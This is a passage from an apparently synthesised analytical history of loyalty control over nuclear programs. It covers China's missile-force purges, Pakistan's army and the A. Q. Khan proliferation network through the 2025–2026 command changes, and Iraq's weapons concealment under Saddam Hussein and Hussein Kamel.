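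The most serious allegation against Zhang Youxia is that he gave the United States information about China's nuclear weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported it in January, citing unnamed people familiar with a briefing for senior officers. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : un général exclu de l’armée après des accusations de fuite nucléaire* (2026) notes that Beijing has never confirmed the allegation and that the published charges do not include it. A government would have good reason to hide such a leak, so the omission doesn't prove the story false, but for now the claim rests on anonymous sources.

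The evidence for corruption inside the missile force is better. In early 2024 American intelligence officials concluded that some silo lids did not open properly and would have interfered with a launch. That April and May, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen that were too low for loading missiles but consistent with repairs to the lids. The Defense Department thinks the investigation probably led the force to repair its silos. No Chinese official has publicly admitted the fault.

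### Whether loyalty makes the weapons safer

Separate custody makes a mutiny or a theft much harder. A brigade commander who wanted to use a nuclear weapon on his own would need the cooperation of the inspection unit and usually the transport regiment, and their superiors would be watching all three. The purges probably strengthen this protection in the short run. Kristensen and colleagues think a leader who distrusts his generals is unlikely to hand them warheads in peacetime. This is mostly good for China's neighbors, since a misread radar screen can't lead someone to launch a warhead that is stored in a mountain.

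Reliability is harder to judge. The party chose these officers for loyalty, but by its own account many of them were selling promotions, and the silos they commanded may not have worked. Its political controls failed to detect this for years. The investigations probably made the missiles more dependable, though the purge also damaged the command.

The damage to the command may last longer. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts. Newcomers can learn the job, but they have seen what happened to their predecessors. An officer who finds a fault in a silo has to decide whether reporting it will earn him credit or an investigation. Hymans's argument about weapons scientists, that fear leads people to shift blame instead of reporting honestly, applies at least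 as well to a missile brigade.

China could probably still retaliate, but more slowly and with more failures than the size of its arsenal suggests. Its mobile launchers can hide in tunnels across huge mountain ranges, and Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not destroy them all. Loyalty control has made the arsenal safer from misuse by China's own officers, but somewhat less reliable against an enemy.

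It does much less to protect against a bad decision by the chairman. Zhang Youxia had fought in a war and had Xi's trust for years, so he had the standing to argue. Zhang Shengmin made his career in political work and discipline. In 2012, as an officer in the Second Artillery, he wrote 16 rules on what party officials there were allowed to say, according to UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*. If Xi misjudged a warning in a crisis, Zhang Shengmin would be the only other member of the commission who could object.

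## Pakistan's army and the A. Q. Khan network, 1972–2026

In Pakistan an elected leader began the bomb program, and the army took it from him. While the army controlled the program, Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran its uranium enrichment laboratory, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. How much the generals knew about the sales is still disputed.

### From Bhutto to the army

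Zulfikar Ali Bhutto came to power in December 1971, just after Pakistan had lost a war with India and its eastern half had become Bangladesh. The next month he told a meeting of scientists that he wanted a bomb. He gave the job to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and put Munir Ahmad Khan, a reactor engineer, in charge of it. The commission set out to make plutonium.

A. Q. Khan was then working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of a European enrichment company. After India's first nuclear test in May 1974, he wrote to Bhutto offering to help, and he returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, recalls a 1979 Washington Post report that Khan took with him "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant". The lists may have been as useful as the blueprints, since they showed which firms could make each part.

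Khan did not want to work under the commission. Kazi writes in *Dr. A. Q. Khan*, a personal tribute posted online, that Khan turned down an offer to head it because the post was too visible, and asked for a separate project that he could run as he liked. Bhutto reportedly told his officials to give Khan whatever he asked for. That conversation is hearsay, but it fits what happened. In July 1976 Khan got his own organization at Kahuta, near Islamabad, which bypassed the commission. He had also asked for an army officer to help with construction, and army engineers built the plant, so the army was part of the enrichment project a year before it took power.

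General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, the army chief, overthrew Bhutto in July 1977, and his government hanged Bhutto in 1979. Feroz Hassan Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, writes that the military has effectively controlled the program since the coup. He is a retired brigadier who held a senior post in the army office that now runs it. Zia supervised the program as both president and army chief, and a committee of senior ministers coordinated the two scientific organizations for him.

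### Two rival laboratories

According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), Zia played the two Khans against each other, favoring first A. Q. Khan and then Munir Khan. One reason was that Zia wrongly believed Munir Khan to be an Ahmadi, a member of a minority that Pakistan's constitution treats as non-Muslim, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Who fathered our bomb*. Zia moved the work on the bomb itself to A. Q. Khan's laboratory, then gave it back to the commission after A. Q. Khan talked about it in public.

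The rivals came to offer complete alternatives. Munir Khan's commission had plutonium and solid-fueled missiles, while A. Q. Khan's laboratory had enriched uranium and liquid-fueled missiles. After India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, both wanted to carry out Pakistan's tests, and the government chose the commission.

Beria had also run parallel projects, but he kept a representative at each plant to watch the director. Khan had much more freedom. The officers who guarded Kahuta watched for outside threats, such as foreign spies and air raids, and the laboratory's head of security answered to Khan. Khan also spent money abroad without an ordinary government audit, because proper accounts would have revealed what Pakistan was buying and from whom.

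General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, denied that the program's accounting was lax. Dawn's *KRL audit report submitted to NCA* quotes him as saying that every payment and all the enriched uranium had been accounted for, and that the whole program cost less than $250 million between 1976 and 1990, including foreign payments. He added that nobody believed it could have been so cheap. The low figure makes the accounts less credible. The same article covers a report that the authorities had finally audited Khan's laboratory, though the army's spokesman denied that any special audit had taken place.

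### What the prime ministers were told

Zia died in a plane crash in August 1988, and Benazir Bhutto, whose father he had hanged, won the election that followed. She and Nawaz Sharif alternated as prime minister until 1999. Feroz Khan describes their control over nuclear policy as "nominal". The civilian president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, and successive army chiefs set its direction. When a power struggle forced the president out in July 1993, he handed all nuclear matters to the army chief, General Abdul Waheed, who kept control of them after Bhutto returned to office that autumn.

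Benazir Bhutto said later that her own officials had told her little. By several accounts, she learned more about the state of the Pakistani bomb from a CIA briefing in Washington in 1989 than from them. She also recalled that Iran's president, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, once asked her to confirm a defense agreement with her generals that she had never heard of. But Beg said he saw a balance sheet for the enrichment program while she was prime minister. If so, the information existed, though she may not have received it.

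Benazir Bhutto and Nawaz Sharif both had reputations to protect. Bhutto visited North Korea in December 1993 and later acknowledged that missile technology was on the agenda, so she certainly knew something. But there is no good evidence that anyone told her Khan was selling centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Sharif had a real part in one decision, to test nuclear weapons in 1998, which ministers and commanders debated in several cabinet committee meetings.

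### How the network worked

The Khan network began as Pakistan's way of buying equipment for its uranium enrichment laboratory at Kahuta. Western governments tried to stop these exports, so Khan's agents ordered parts and machines one by one from many firms, mostly in Europe, and used front companies to hide the destination. By the mid-1980s the laboratory was replacing its first centrifuges with a better type, which left Khan with surplus machines. He also had a full set of drawings and middlemen who were used to shipping such goods in secret, and he began selling centrifuge technology.

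The network's hub was Dubai, where a Sri Lankan businessman, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, handled orders and payments. Companies he controlled received goods from several countries and sent them on under false descriptions. Later, when Libya wanted more centrifuges than Kahuta could spare, the network had new parts made. A factory in Malaysia produced some of them, and its owners said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey and South Africa worked on other equipment. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that Khan had dealt with people in 20 countries, according to RUSI's *The Khan network*.

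The dates and quantities below come mostly from what Iran and Libya told the IAEA, and those for North Korea come from the 2006 memoir of Pervez Musharraf, the general who ruled Pakistan from 1999 to 2008.

| Customer | When | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | From 1987, and again from about 1994 | Drawings and sample parts for an early centrifuge, then parts for about 500 machines and drawings of a later type |
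| North Korea | Late 1990s to about 2000 | About two dozen centrifuges, with technical help |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, uranium gas to feed them, the first deliveries of an order for 10,000 newer machines, and a bomb design |

The network also failed to make some sales. In October 1990 a middleman who claimed to speak for Khan offered Iraq help with a bomb, but the Iraqis suspected a trap, and the Gulf War began before any deal was made.

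Khan supplied no customer with bomb fuel, and by 2003 Libya had only a few centrifuges running, so RUSI slightly overstates the network's reach when it describes it as the first private enterprise to control all the necessary elements of a nuclear weapons program. But buyers could keep and copy the drawings and the bomb design, as a thief could copy the weights of an AI model, and no government can be sure how many copies remain.

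### The BBC China

American and British intelligence had penetrated the network some time before they broke it up. In September 2003 George Tenet, the CIA director, showed Musharraf drawings of Pakistani centrifuges that had turned up abroad. In early October the German owner of the *BBC China*, a cargo ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials there removed five containers of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia but missed another container, which reached Libya. The Libyans reported it themselves in March 2004.

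Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had begun to change his policy before the seizure, opening secret talks with Britain and the United States that spring. The seizure made it much harder for him to hide anything. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear program, and then handed over its equipment and papers. The papers included the bomb design, partly in Chinese and packed in bags from an Islamabad tailor. Iran, under pressure from inspectors, had also admitted that autumn to buying parts through foreign middlemen. Pakistan's government could no longer plausibly deny that the technology came from Kahuta.

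### Alone, with approval, or unwatched

Musharraf moved Khan out of the laboratory in 2001 and made him an adviser, then dismissed him from that post in January 2004. On 4 February Khan confessed on television, in English, taking full responsibility and saying that no official had authorized what he did. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest. No court heard the evidence, and Pakistan refused to let American or IAEA investigators question Khan in person.

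In 2008, as Musharraf was losing power, Khan retracted his confession. He said that the authorities had given him the statement to read and had pressed him to take the blame. He also claimed that the army had supervised the loading of centrifuges onto a North Korean aircraft in 2000, and that Musharraf must have agreed to it. The government denied this. A court ended Khan's house arrest in February 2009. He died in 2021 and was still a hero to many Pakistanis.

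Neither statement is very reliable by itself, because Khan needed a pardon in 2004 and wanted his reputation back in 2008. The official denials are hardly more reliable. *Pakistan and the issue of Nuclear Proliferation* (2008), in the journal of Pakistan's National Defence University, puts the subject under the heading "Mythology", four years after the president had pardoned Khan for it.

Feroz Khan's book *Eating Grass* (2012) offers the most detailed case that A. Q. Khan acted for himself. According to the Arms Control Association's review, it portrays a vain man who began as the military's buyer abroad and became "a profit-seeking proliferator". The political scientist Christine Fair calls the book a must-read, partly for anyone curious about what the Pakistani army would like the world to believe. In his 2019 essay, Feroz Khan concedes more, writing that "loose oversight" enabled the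 transfers and that it took several years to bring the program under control.

*Pakistan and the Islamic bomb*, a review in Dawn, asks how different Khan's private sales were from the state's own use of him and others to get fuel and equipment from Libya, North Korea and China. The question is a difficult one for the army's account. If officers regularly saw Khan's people load unmarked crates on official business, a private shipment would have looked the same. But that similarity also means that a single flight or crate can't show who approved it.

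Abbas argues in *For Islam and against America* that the motives and the people involved differed from one customer to the next, and the evidence does support different conclusions about each.

The sales to Libya are the strongest evidence that the network acted for private profit. It expected to earn well over $100 million from Gaddafi, and it is hard to see what the army would have gained by giving him a bomb design that would embarrass Pakistan if anyone found it.

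Khan's dealings with Iran may have had some approval from above. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, said that Beg warned him in January 1990 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran if the United States cut off arms. Beg denied it. Even if Rowen was right, a threat made in 1990 is not evidence that the army approved the first deal in 1987, when Zia was in charge.

The case against the army is strongest over North Korea. Khan's laboratory was buying North Korean missiles for the army with the generals' knowledge, and aircraft were flying between the two countries. Musharraf wrote in his memoir that his officers, acting on a tip, searched a plane bound for North Korea and found nothing, probably because someone had warned Khan's people. This may or may not be the flight that Khan described. In both accounts, army officers were beside an aircraft that they had reason to think was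 carrying nuclear equipment. By his own account, Musharraf suspected Khan well before the *BBC China* sailed, and he responded by quietly removing him from his post without a trial.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies' *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007) warned that much of the public evidence is fragmentary or ambiguous, and said where it could not reach a firm judgment. Neglect is the best-supported explanation, because it has to be true in any version of events. If Khan acted alone, the army failed to notice for more than fifteen years, and if some generals approved, nobody else in the government was in a position to find out. The army kept the laboratory's secrets from everyone, including the people who might have caught him.

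AFP reported in 2007 that the institute had identified about 40 of Khan's associates, only a few of whom were in prison. Investigators believed that none of them was still in the business, but were less sure about people they had never identified. Dawn reported that Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited the study, said Pakistan still depended to some extent on illicit suppliers for its own weapons.

### The Strategic Plans Division

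The reform began before the scandal broke. After the 1998 tests the army needed a proper system of command, and in early 1999 it set up the Strategic Plans Division (SPD). Musharraf announced the National Command Authority in February 2000, four months after he seized power, and made the SPD its secretariat. The authority is a committee of ministers and military chiefs that sets nuclear policy and has sole power to order the use of nuclear weapons.

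The SPD does nearly everything else, including weapons development, budgets, storage, war plans and arms control. A three-star army general heads it, with more than 100 officers from the three services under him. Feroz Khan thinks no other nuclear state has anything like it. In peacetime its security division guards the warheads in storage, while the services train with the missiles and aircraft at their own bases. Feroz Khan thinks the warheads probably need a code that the SPD would release only on the authority's orders, though the army publishes no details.

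Pakistan, like China, keeps its warheads apart from its missiles. But it shares a long border with India, which has a stronger army, and in 2011 it tested a missile with a range of about 60 to 70 kilometers, meant for use against invading Indian troops. Warheads for that missile would have to leave storage early in a war. Feroz Khan expects that officers in the field might then receive standing instructions for what to do if they lost contact with headquarters. That could move command authority down to the people with custody of the warheads just when the danger of a mistake was greatest.

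In December 2007, two days before lifting a state of emergency, Musharraf issued an ordinance that put the staff, budgets and audits of both laboratories, the missile makers and the space agency under the National Command Authority. This was the change that mattered most for the Khan affair. On paper, Khan's successors now had to account for their spending, though their supervisors were army officers. No transfers on a similar scale have come to light since.

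Musharraf's ordinance had made the president chairman of the authority, with the prime minister as his deputy and four cabinet ministers among the members. The next president, Asif Ali Zardari, handed the chair to the prime minister, leaving the authority with one civilian fewer. In 2010 parliament turned the ordinance into the National Command Authority Act, which let the prime minister delegate some or all of his powers to the general who chaired the joint chiefs of staff or to the head of the SPD. Nawaz Sharif's party promised in 2013 to reform the system but did not do so after winning the election. According to Feroz Khan, parliament avoids the subject because it is so sensitive. His evidence suggests that the scientists came under much closer control after 2000, but civilians gained little say over the army.

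### The command change of 2025

The 27th Amendment, which took effect on 13 November 2025, changed Article 243 of *The Constitution of Pakistan*. It made the army chief the Chief of Defense Forces as well, and abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, to whom the Strategic Plans Division (SPD) had reported. The prime minister fills the new post of Commander of the National Strategic Command from the army, on the army chief's recommendation. Previously, the president appointed the chairman and the army chief separately, on the prime minister's advice, so neither general owed his post to the other.

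Under the amendment, field marshals also keep their rank for life, have the same immunity from prosecution as the president, and can be removed only through the procedure for impeaching a president. Pakistan's only current field marshal is Asim Munir, the army chief.

Under the *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025), the strategic commander serves three years, the prime minister can reappoint him or extend his term if the army chief recommends it, and no court may question the appointment. The post stayed empty for eight months, until Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, Nawaz's brother, promoted General Aamer Raza to fill it on 24 July 2026 (Geo News, *PM appoints Gen Aamer Raza as Commander National Strategic Command*, 2026). In *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief*, Banerji (2026) expects the head of the SPD to report to Raza, and thinks Raza owes his promotion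 to his loyalty to Munir during the unrest of 2023. Banerji used to run the Pakistan desk of India's foreign intelligence service, so his view of why Raza was promoted should be read with some caution.

In late August 2026 parliament passed two more bills on the day the cabinet approved them, while opposition members protested and walked out. Arab News' *Pakistan parliament gives chief of defense forces operational command over military* (2026) reports that the first gave Munir operational command of all three services, with power to retire or discharge their personnel. The law minister called the legislation technical. Even the Pakistan Peoples Party, a government ally and the Bhuttos' party, objected to how ministers had brought it to the house.

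The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* replaces the chairman of the joint chiefs with the army chief wherever the 2010 act names the chairman, and backdates the change to 27 November 2025. The authority has the same number of officers as before, because the strategic commander takes the vacant seat. But the strategic commander now depends on the army chief for his appointment, and the prime minister can delegate to the army chief any power that could once be delegated to the chairman.

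The government's defenders have some good points. A single chain of command is quicker in a crisis, and every chairman since 1997 had been an army officer anyway. Hafiz Ahsaan Ahmad Khokhar, a Supreme Court advocate quoted in The Indian Express' *Pakistan grants Army chief unprecedented legal power over all armed forces* (2026), compares the new post to those in Britain, Canada and Australia, though in those countries the post rotates among the services. The prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority, which still makes the final decision on nuclear use, according to Outlook India's *Asim Munir’s Expanding Power In Pakistan*.

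That chair is the main civilian check, and it is weaker than it was in 2010. Munir is now the prime minister's principal military adviser, and nobody can command the nuclear forces without his recommendation. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) concludes that the amendment gives Munir full command of the SPD. If someone inside the program were again selling nuclear technology with a general's approval, the prime minister would have to rely on the army to find out.

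## Saddam Hussein's security apparatus and Iraq's weapons, 1979–2003

Saddam Hussein's security services hid Iraq's weapons programs so thoroughly that the government could not prove it had ended them. Secrecy caused a different problem in Pakistan, where it let one scientist sell nuclear technology for more than fifteen years.

### Two scientists in prison

Saddam became president in July 1979, after years overseeing Iraq's nuclear research as deputy to his predecessor. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings, describes a gathering of leading scientists late that year. The director of the nuclear center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, told them that Saddam wanted the work to take a more "strategic" direction, and they understood this to mean weapons.

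In December the security police arrested Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist and senior scientist at the atomic energy commission. He was a devout Shia, and the regime was rounding up Shia activists, so the arrest may not have been about the bomb at first. Al-Shahristani has said that he objected to weapons work, that interrogators tortured him, and that the head of the intelligence service later asked him to help build a bomb. He refused and spent eleven years in prison before escaping during the Gulf War.

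Jafar Dhia Jafar, a British-trained physicist, spoke up for al-Shahristani, and in January 1980 the police detained him too. After his release in September 1981, he agreed to lead the weapons effort. Imprisonment thus gave Saddam a capable scientific leader, but the program lost Jafar's work for about twenty months and al-Shahristani's for good. Stalin, by comparison, had let Kapitsa leave the Soviet project and keep his freedom.

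### Four routes and a promise

In June 1981, while Jafar was still in detention, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha. Saddam responded by giving the nuclear program more resources. He also told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help because it might alert intelligence agencies. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, this restriction ruled out plutonium and, for the time being, large-scale centrifuge enrichment.

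The atomic energy commission reorganized itself for weapons work in January 1982 and explored four ways of enriching uranium: electromagnets, gaseous diffusion, lasers and centrifuges. The electromagnetic method, which the Americans and Soviets had used in the 1940s, made the most progress. It first separated uranium isotopes in January 1986.

Groves and Beria had also funded parallel methods, but Iraq had far fewer scientists to spread among them. Its teams were isolated from each other. Hussein Kamel, who later ran the program, told UN inspectors that nobody at Tuwaitha, not even Jafar, had anything to do with the centrifuge project, and that "all worked on their own". UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), the inspectors' record of that conversation, describes the same pattern in the missile work. Two generals each had a team developing the same kind of fuse, and two other groups built competing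 missiles, one in aluminum and one in steel.

In April 1985 the commission's vice-chairman, Humam Abdul Khaliq, promised Saddam that the program would meet its objectives by 1990, apparently without asking the commission's other leaders. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who worked in Iraqi archives, describes what happened next in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016). Although the scientists had not specified what they would achieve, by 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. They shouted at each other and reorganized, but nobody would tell Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Kamel. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the weapons program.

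Braut-Hegghammer finds that Saddam never had a clear picture of the work, because he knew no nuclear science and his scientists passed on only selected information. He realized this and tried to correct it, with mixed results. Beria faced the same difficulty, but he could compare his physicists' answers with stolen American ones. Saddam's security services could identify disloyal scientists, but they probably couldn't judge whether an enrichment machine would work.

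### Kamel's two jobs

Kamel was a second lieutenant in Saddam's bodyguard in 1979. He rose quickly, helped by his marriage to Saddam's eldest daughter in 1983. The fullest account of his career is in the 2004 final report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion. It is usually called the Duelfer Report, after the group's head, Charles Duelfer.

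In 1983 Saddam made Kamel director of the Special Security Organization, which protected the president. He later gave Kamel supervision of the Republican Guard, including the Special Republican Guard, the units closest to the president. The Iraq Survey Group concludes that Kamel in effect controlled all of Saddam's security organizations. In 1987 Saddam also put him in charge of the military industries. By 1988 Kamel was a minister with authority over heavy and light industry, the atomic energy commission, and Petrochemical Complex 3, whose actual purpose was to build a nuclear bomb.

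Beria controlled the police and the bomb project at the same time for only sixteen weeks before his colleagues arrested him. Kamel's control of both was less formal but lasted longer, and the security service was still passing his orders to guard units in 1991. He had no technical training. He could have anyone dismissed or put under suspicion, and few people could question his spending. A former subordinate who later took over the military industries said that nobody there could control him and that everyone feared him.

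Kamel became so frustrated with the nuclear program that he threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused a delay, but according to Braut-Hegghammer, he never carried out the threat. The scientists were difficult to replace, and it would have been hard to prove that a delay was deliberate in a program whose leaders routinely blamed each other.

Kamel's freedom to break Saddam's rules probably helped most. He ignored the ban on foreign help and bought equipment in Germany and elsewhere in the late 1980s. A scientist who did this without permission would have risked prison, but Kamel was Saddam's son-in-law and could take the chance. The program then began to make some progress, and Kamel's rank mattered at least as much to this as his threats. That progress complicates Hymans's thesis that coercive management ruins nuclear projects.

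### The crash program of 1990

Saddam invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, before the program could produce a bomb. Kamel ordered a crash effort to build one within six months. US and UN officials later said that the target date was April 1991 and that the weapon was meant for use against the American-led forces gathering in the Gulf (*Iraq's Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed*, Los Angeles Times, 1995).

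Iraq had no enrichment plant that could supply a bomb in that time, so it planned to use highly enriched uranium from its French and Soviet research reactors. IAEA inspectors regularly checked this fuel, and taking it would have broken Iraq's treaty commitments. The fresh French fuel contained only 372 grams of uranium-235, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Another 35.6 kilograms had already been in a reactor, and technicians would have had to extract it chemically from radioactive fuel, which was difficult to do quickly.

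By January 1991 Iraq was ready to start processing the Soviet fuel, but the American bombing campaign began on the 17th. The IAEA later confirmed that Iraq had not diverted any of the fuel. It thought the crash program could have brought a first bomb closer if Iraqi engineers had recovered enough uranium of the right quality.

The April deadline was almost certainly impossible. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, inspectors concluded that Iraq might have finished a bomb design by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved certain technical problems. The 1988 design was too heavy for Iraq's missiles, and the designers were under orders to reduce it to about a tonne. Kamel recalled studies of devices weighing twelve, nine and then five tons.

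Even if everything had worked, the reactor fuel would have made only one or two weapons, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*. A larger supply depended on the slower enrichment program. Kamel, whom Saddam had put in charge after the scientists failed to deliver, also misled him. In the autumn of 1990 he told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of acquiring nuclear weapons. Saddam was then deciding whether to face a war over Kuwait, but there is no good evidence that the claim changed his decision.

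### Hiding the records and destroying the weapons

The cease-fire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA was to dismantle the nuclear program, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was to deal with the rest. Economic sanctions would continue until Iraq complied.

Saddam at first ordered the centrifuge work to resume. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran it, remembered Kamel furiously urging the scientists to hurry. Saddam soon reversed the order because he wanted to avoid another war, and Kamel persuaded him to declare only what the inspectors already knew. Kamel told Jafar, who was preparing the nuclear declaration, not to write about anything else. Iraq's first declarations therefore covered only part of its missile and chemical programs and omitted nuclear and biological weapons.

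Kamel and Saddam's son Qusay ran the concealment through the security services. Kamel ordered the weapons establishments to hand over their technical records, which only the security services were allowed to destroy. In April and May 1991 trucks delivered the records to the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard. Security men loaded some nuclear papers into a railroad car and moved it back and forth between Baghdad and western Iraq. The main collection went to a guard officer's house and later to a safe house near the presidential palace. At the Rashdiya centrifuge laboratory, Obeidi had to strip the building to its frame, remove the topsoil and build a replica with no trace of enriched uranium.

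The inspectors were more thorough than Saddam had expected, and in July 1991 he ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. The Iraqis kept no proper record of this and destroyed many documents that could have confirmed it. According to a CIA review quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the aim was to make Iraq's false declarations accurate "in a legalistic sense", since the undeclared weapons would no longer exist. A careful inventory would have defeated this purpose by proving that the declarations had been false when Iraq made them.

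Amir al-Sa'adi, an adviser to Saddam, later compared the damage done by this decision to that of invading Kuwait. The secret destruction meant that Iraq had largely disarmed but could not show it. When inspectors found evidence of a hidden site, Iraq usually admitted to that site and no more. At Al-Atheer, where scientists had worked on bomb design, Iraq let the inspectors demolish eight buildings rather than explain what they were for. Jafar said afterward that one cover-up had led to another, according to a passage by the historian Gudrun Harrer quoted in Milan's *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*.

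In August 1991 Saddam complained to advisers that he had given up his weapons and the Americans had not offered "even a piece of bread" in return.

Scholars disagree about how much of the failure was Iraq's own fault. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders were trapped because both further admissions and further denials made the UN less likely to lift sanctions. Saddam also could not be sure that his officials were carrying out his orders, and they feared his anger if they disclosed something new, even with permission. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of this but puts more blame on the United States, which never convincingly promised to lift the sanctions if Iraq complied.

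The orders to the scientists support Braut-Hegghammer's emphasis on internal confusion. In 1991 Kamel said he would order scientists to hide evidence of the biological program in their homes. In 1993 one employee of the military industries had to sign a statement accepting that he would face death if he broke the UN restrictions. In 1996 and 1997 officials again threatened scientists with execution, now for keeping documents at home. A scientist who still had papers at home had obeyed the earlier order but was violating the later one, and admitting it might have been as dangerous as staying silent.

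### Kamel defects

In May 1995 Kamel was still advising secrecy. At a meeting with Saddam, he asked whether to announce the remaining programs or conceal them, and mentioned an undeclared problem in the nuclear file. But he recommended against admitting that Iraq had loaded biological agents into weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted making the agents but denied weaponizing them.

Five weeks later Kamel fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, both Saddam's daughters. (Accounts put the date between 7 and 9 August.) King Hussein of Jordan blamed a long family crisis, and Kamel's feud with Saddam's son Uday was probably the main reason. Kamel himself spoke of Iraq's decline under sanctions. His defection does not seem to have begun as a protest against the weapons programs, which he had run and then hidden.

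The government had to guess what Kamel would reveal. Qusay questioned the officer who was looking after the hidden records, and guards drove the records to a farm west of Baghdad. They burned papers there for nearly two days, destroying about a quarter of the collection. Then new orders arrived, and a convoy took the rest by night to Kamel's chicken farm. The Iraq Survey Group reports that someone had seen a chance to blame him for the whole concealment.

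On 20 August Iraqi officials led Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, to the farm as he was about to leave the country. Inspectors found more than a hundred trunks and boxes of records, as well as tons of metal. They noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt over them to suggest they had been there for years.

Ekéus met Kamel in Amman two days later, with an IAEA official, another inspector and an interpreter from the Jordanian court. They talked for about three hours. Kamel said that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons and that "all weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed". He also said that Iraq had kept missile blueprints, molds and computer disks on the nuclear program. He added that two Scud missile launchers were hidden with the Special Republican Guard. When an inspector asked why anyone would keep launchers without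 missiles, Kamel called it "the first step to return to production".

Kamel was well placed to know these things, but he was not reliable on everything. He gave conflicting answers about whether the biological weapons had been destroyed before or after the inspectors arrived. He denied the crash program but conceded there had been a decision to use the French uranium. He laughed off the claim that he had been responsible for hiding past programs. The Iraqi government was partly right about that, since he had directed the concealment for years, although the boxes at his farm had been planted.

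The Iraqi government had already told the IAEA about the crash program when the agency's official raised it with Kamel in Amman, though histories often credit Kamel with revealing it. Ekéus also already knew about the biological bombs. Fearing what Kamel would tell the inspectors, Iraq had started making the admissions itself before he spoke to them. It then withdrew its July declaration and acknowledged about 200 biological bombs, along with missile warheads. The UN destroyed Al-Hakam, the main plant for making biological agents.

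### The killing of February 1996

Kamel and his brother went back to Iraq in February 1996, supposedly after Saddam promised to pardon them. The authorities separated them from their families and put them under house arrest, and their wives, Saddam's daughters, divorced them within days. Then armed relatives, led by Saddam's cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid, came to the house to restore the family's honor. In the shoot-out they killed Kamel, his brother, their father, and their sister and her children.

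Saddam publicly approved the killing as the removal of an "ailing finger" from the family's hand. He also claimed that he would have prevented it if he had known, because he meant his pardons. The two statements are hard to believe together, since the brothers were in his custody. Kamel's years in command of the guards did not protect him once he had lost Saddam's favor, because the soldiers had always answered to Saddam and Qusay had long since taken over much of the security apparatus.

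### What Iraq could not prove

Iraq briefly hoped that handing over the boxes would earn it some trust, but their contents showed the inspectors how much the security services had hidden. The disclosures persuaded Western governments that Iraq was good at deception, although the CIA's later review concluded that the biggest concealment operations had ended in 1995.

UNSCOM began to investigate the concealment, requesting records from the Special Security Organization and access to guard barracks and presidential sites. The men who had hidden the files also protected Saddam, so inspectors could not look into how they had done it without coming close to his personal security. Saddam had good reason to fear this because the United States openly wanted him removed from power. But if he had given the records to an ordinary ministry in 1991, the inspectors would have had less reason to examine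 his bodyguard.

The missing paperwork from the secret destruction was still an obstacle in August 1998. According to *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*, UNSCOM asked Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz for the June–July 1991 order specifying what to destroy and what to keep, and for the reports on how officials had carried it out. Two days after the talks, Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating. Saddam had told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In December the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days.

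Kamel became useful to the American government again before the 2003 invasion. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney cited his defection as a reminder that "we often learn more" from defectors than from inspections. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made a similar argument in December. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had admitted making four tons of the nerve agent VX only after Kamel's defection. None of them mentioned that Kamel had also said the weapons were gone.

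A few weeks before the invasion, Newsweek reported Kamel's testimony that Iraq's weapons had been destroyed. It added that inspectors had kept this quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. A CIA spokesman called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", according to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed*. The inspectors' notes soon became public and confirmed that Kamel had said it. *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*, by the American media watchdog FAIR, criticized officials and journalists who had relied on Kamel without mentioning this testimony.

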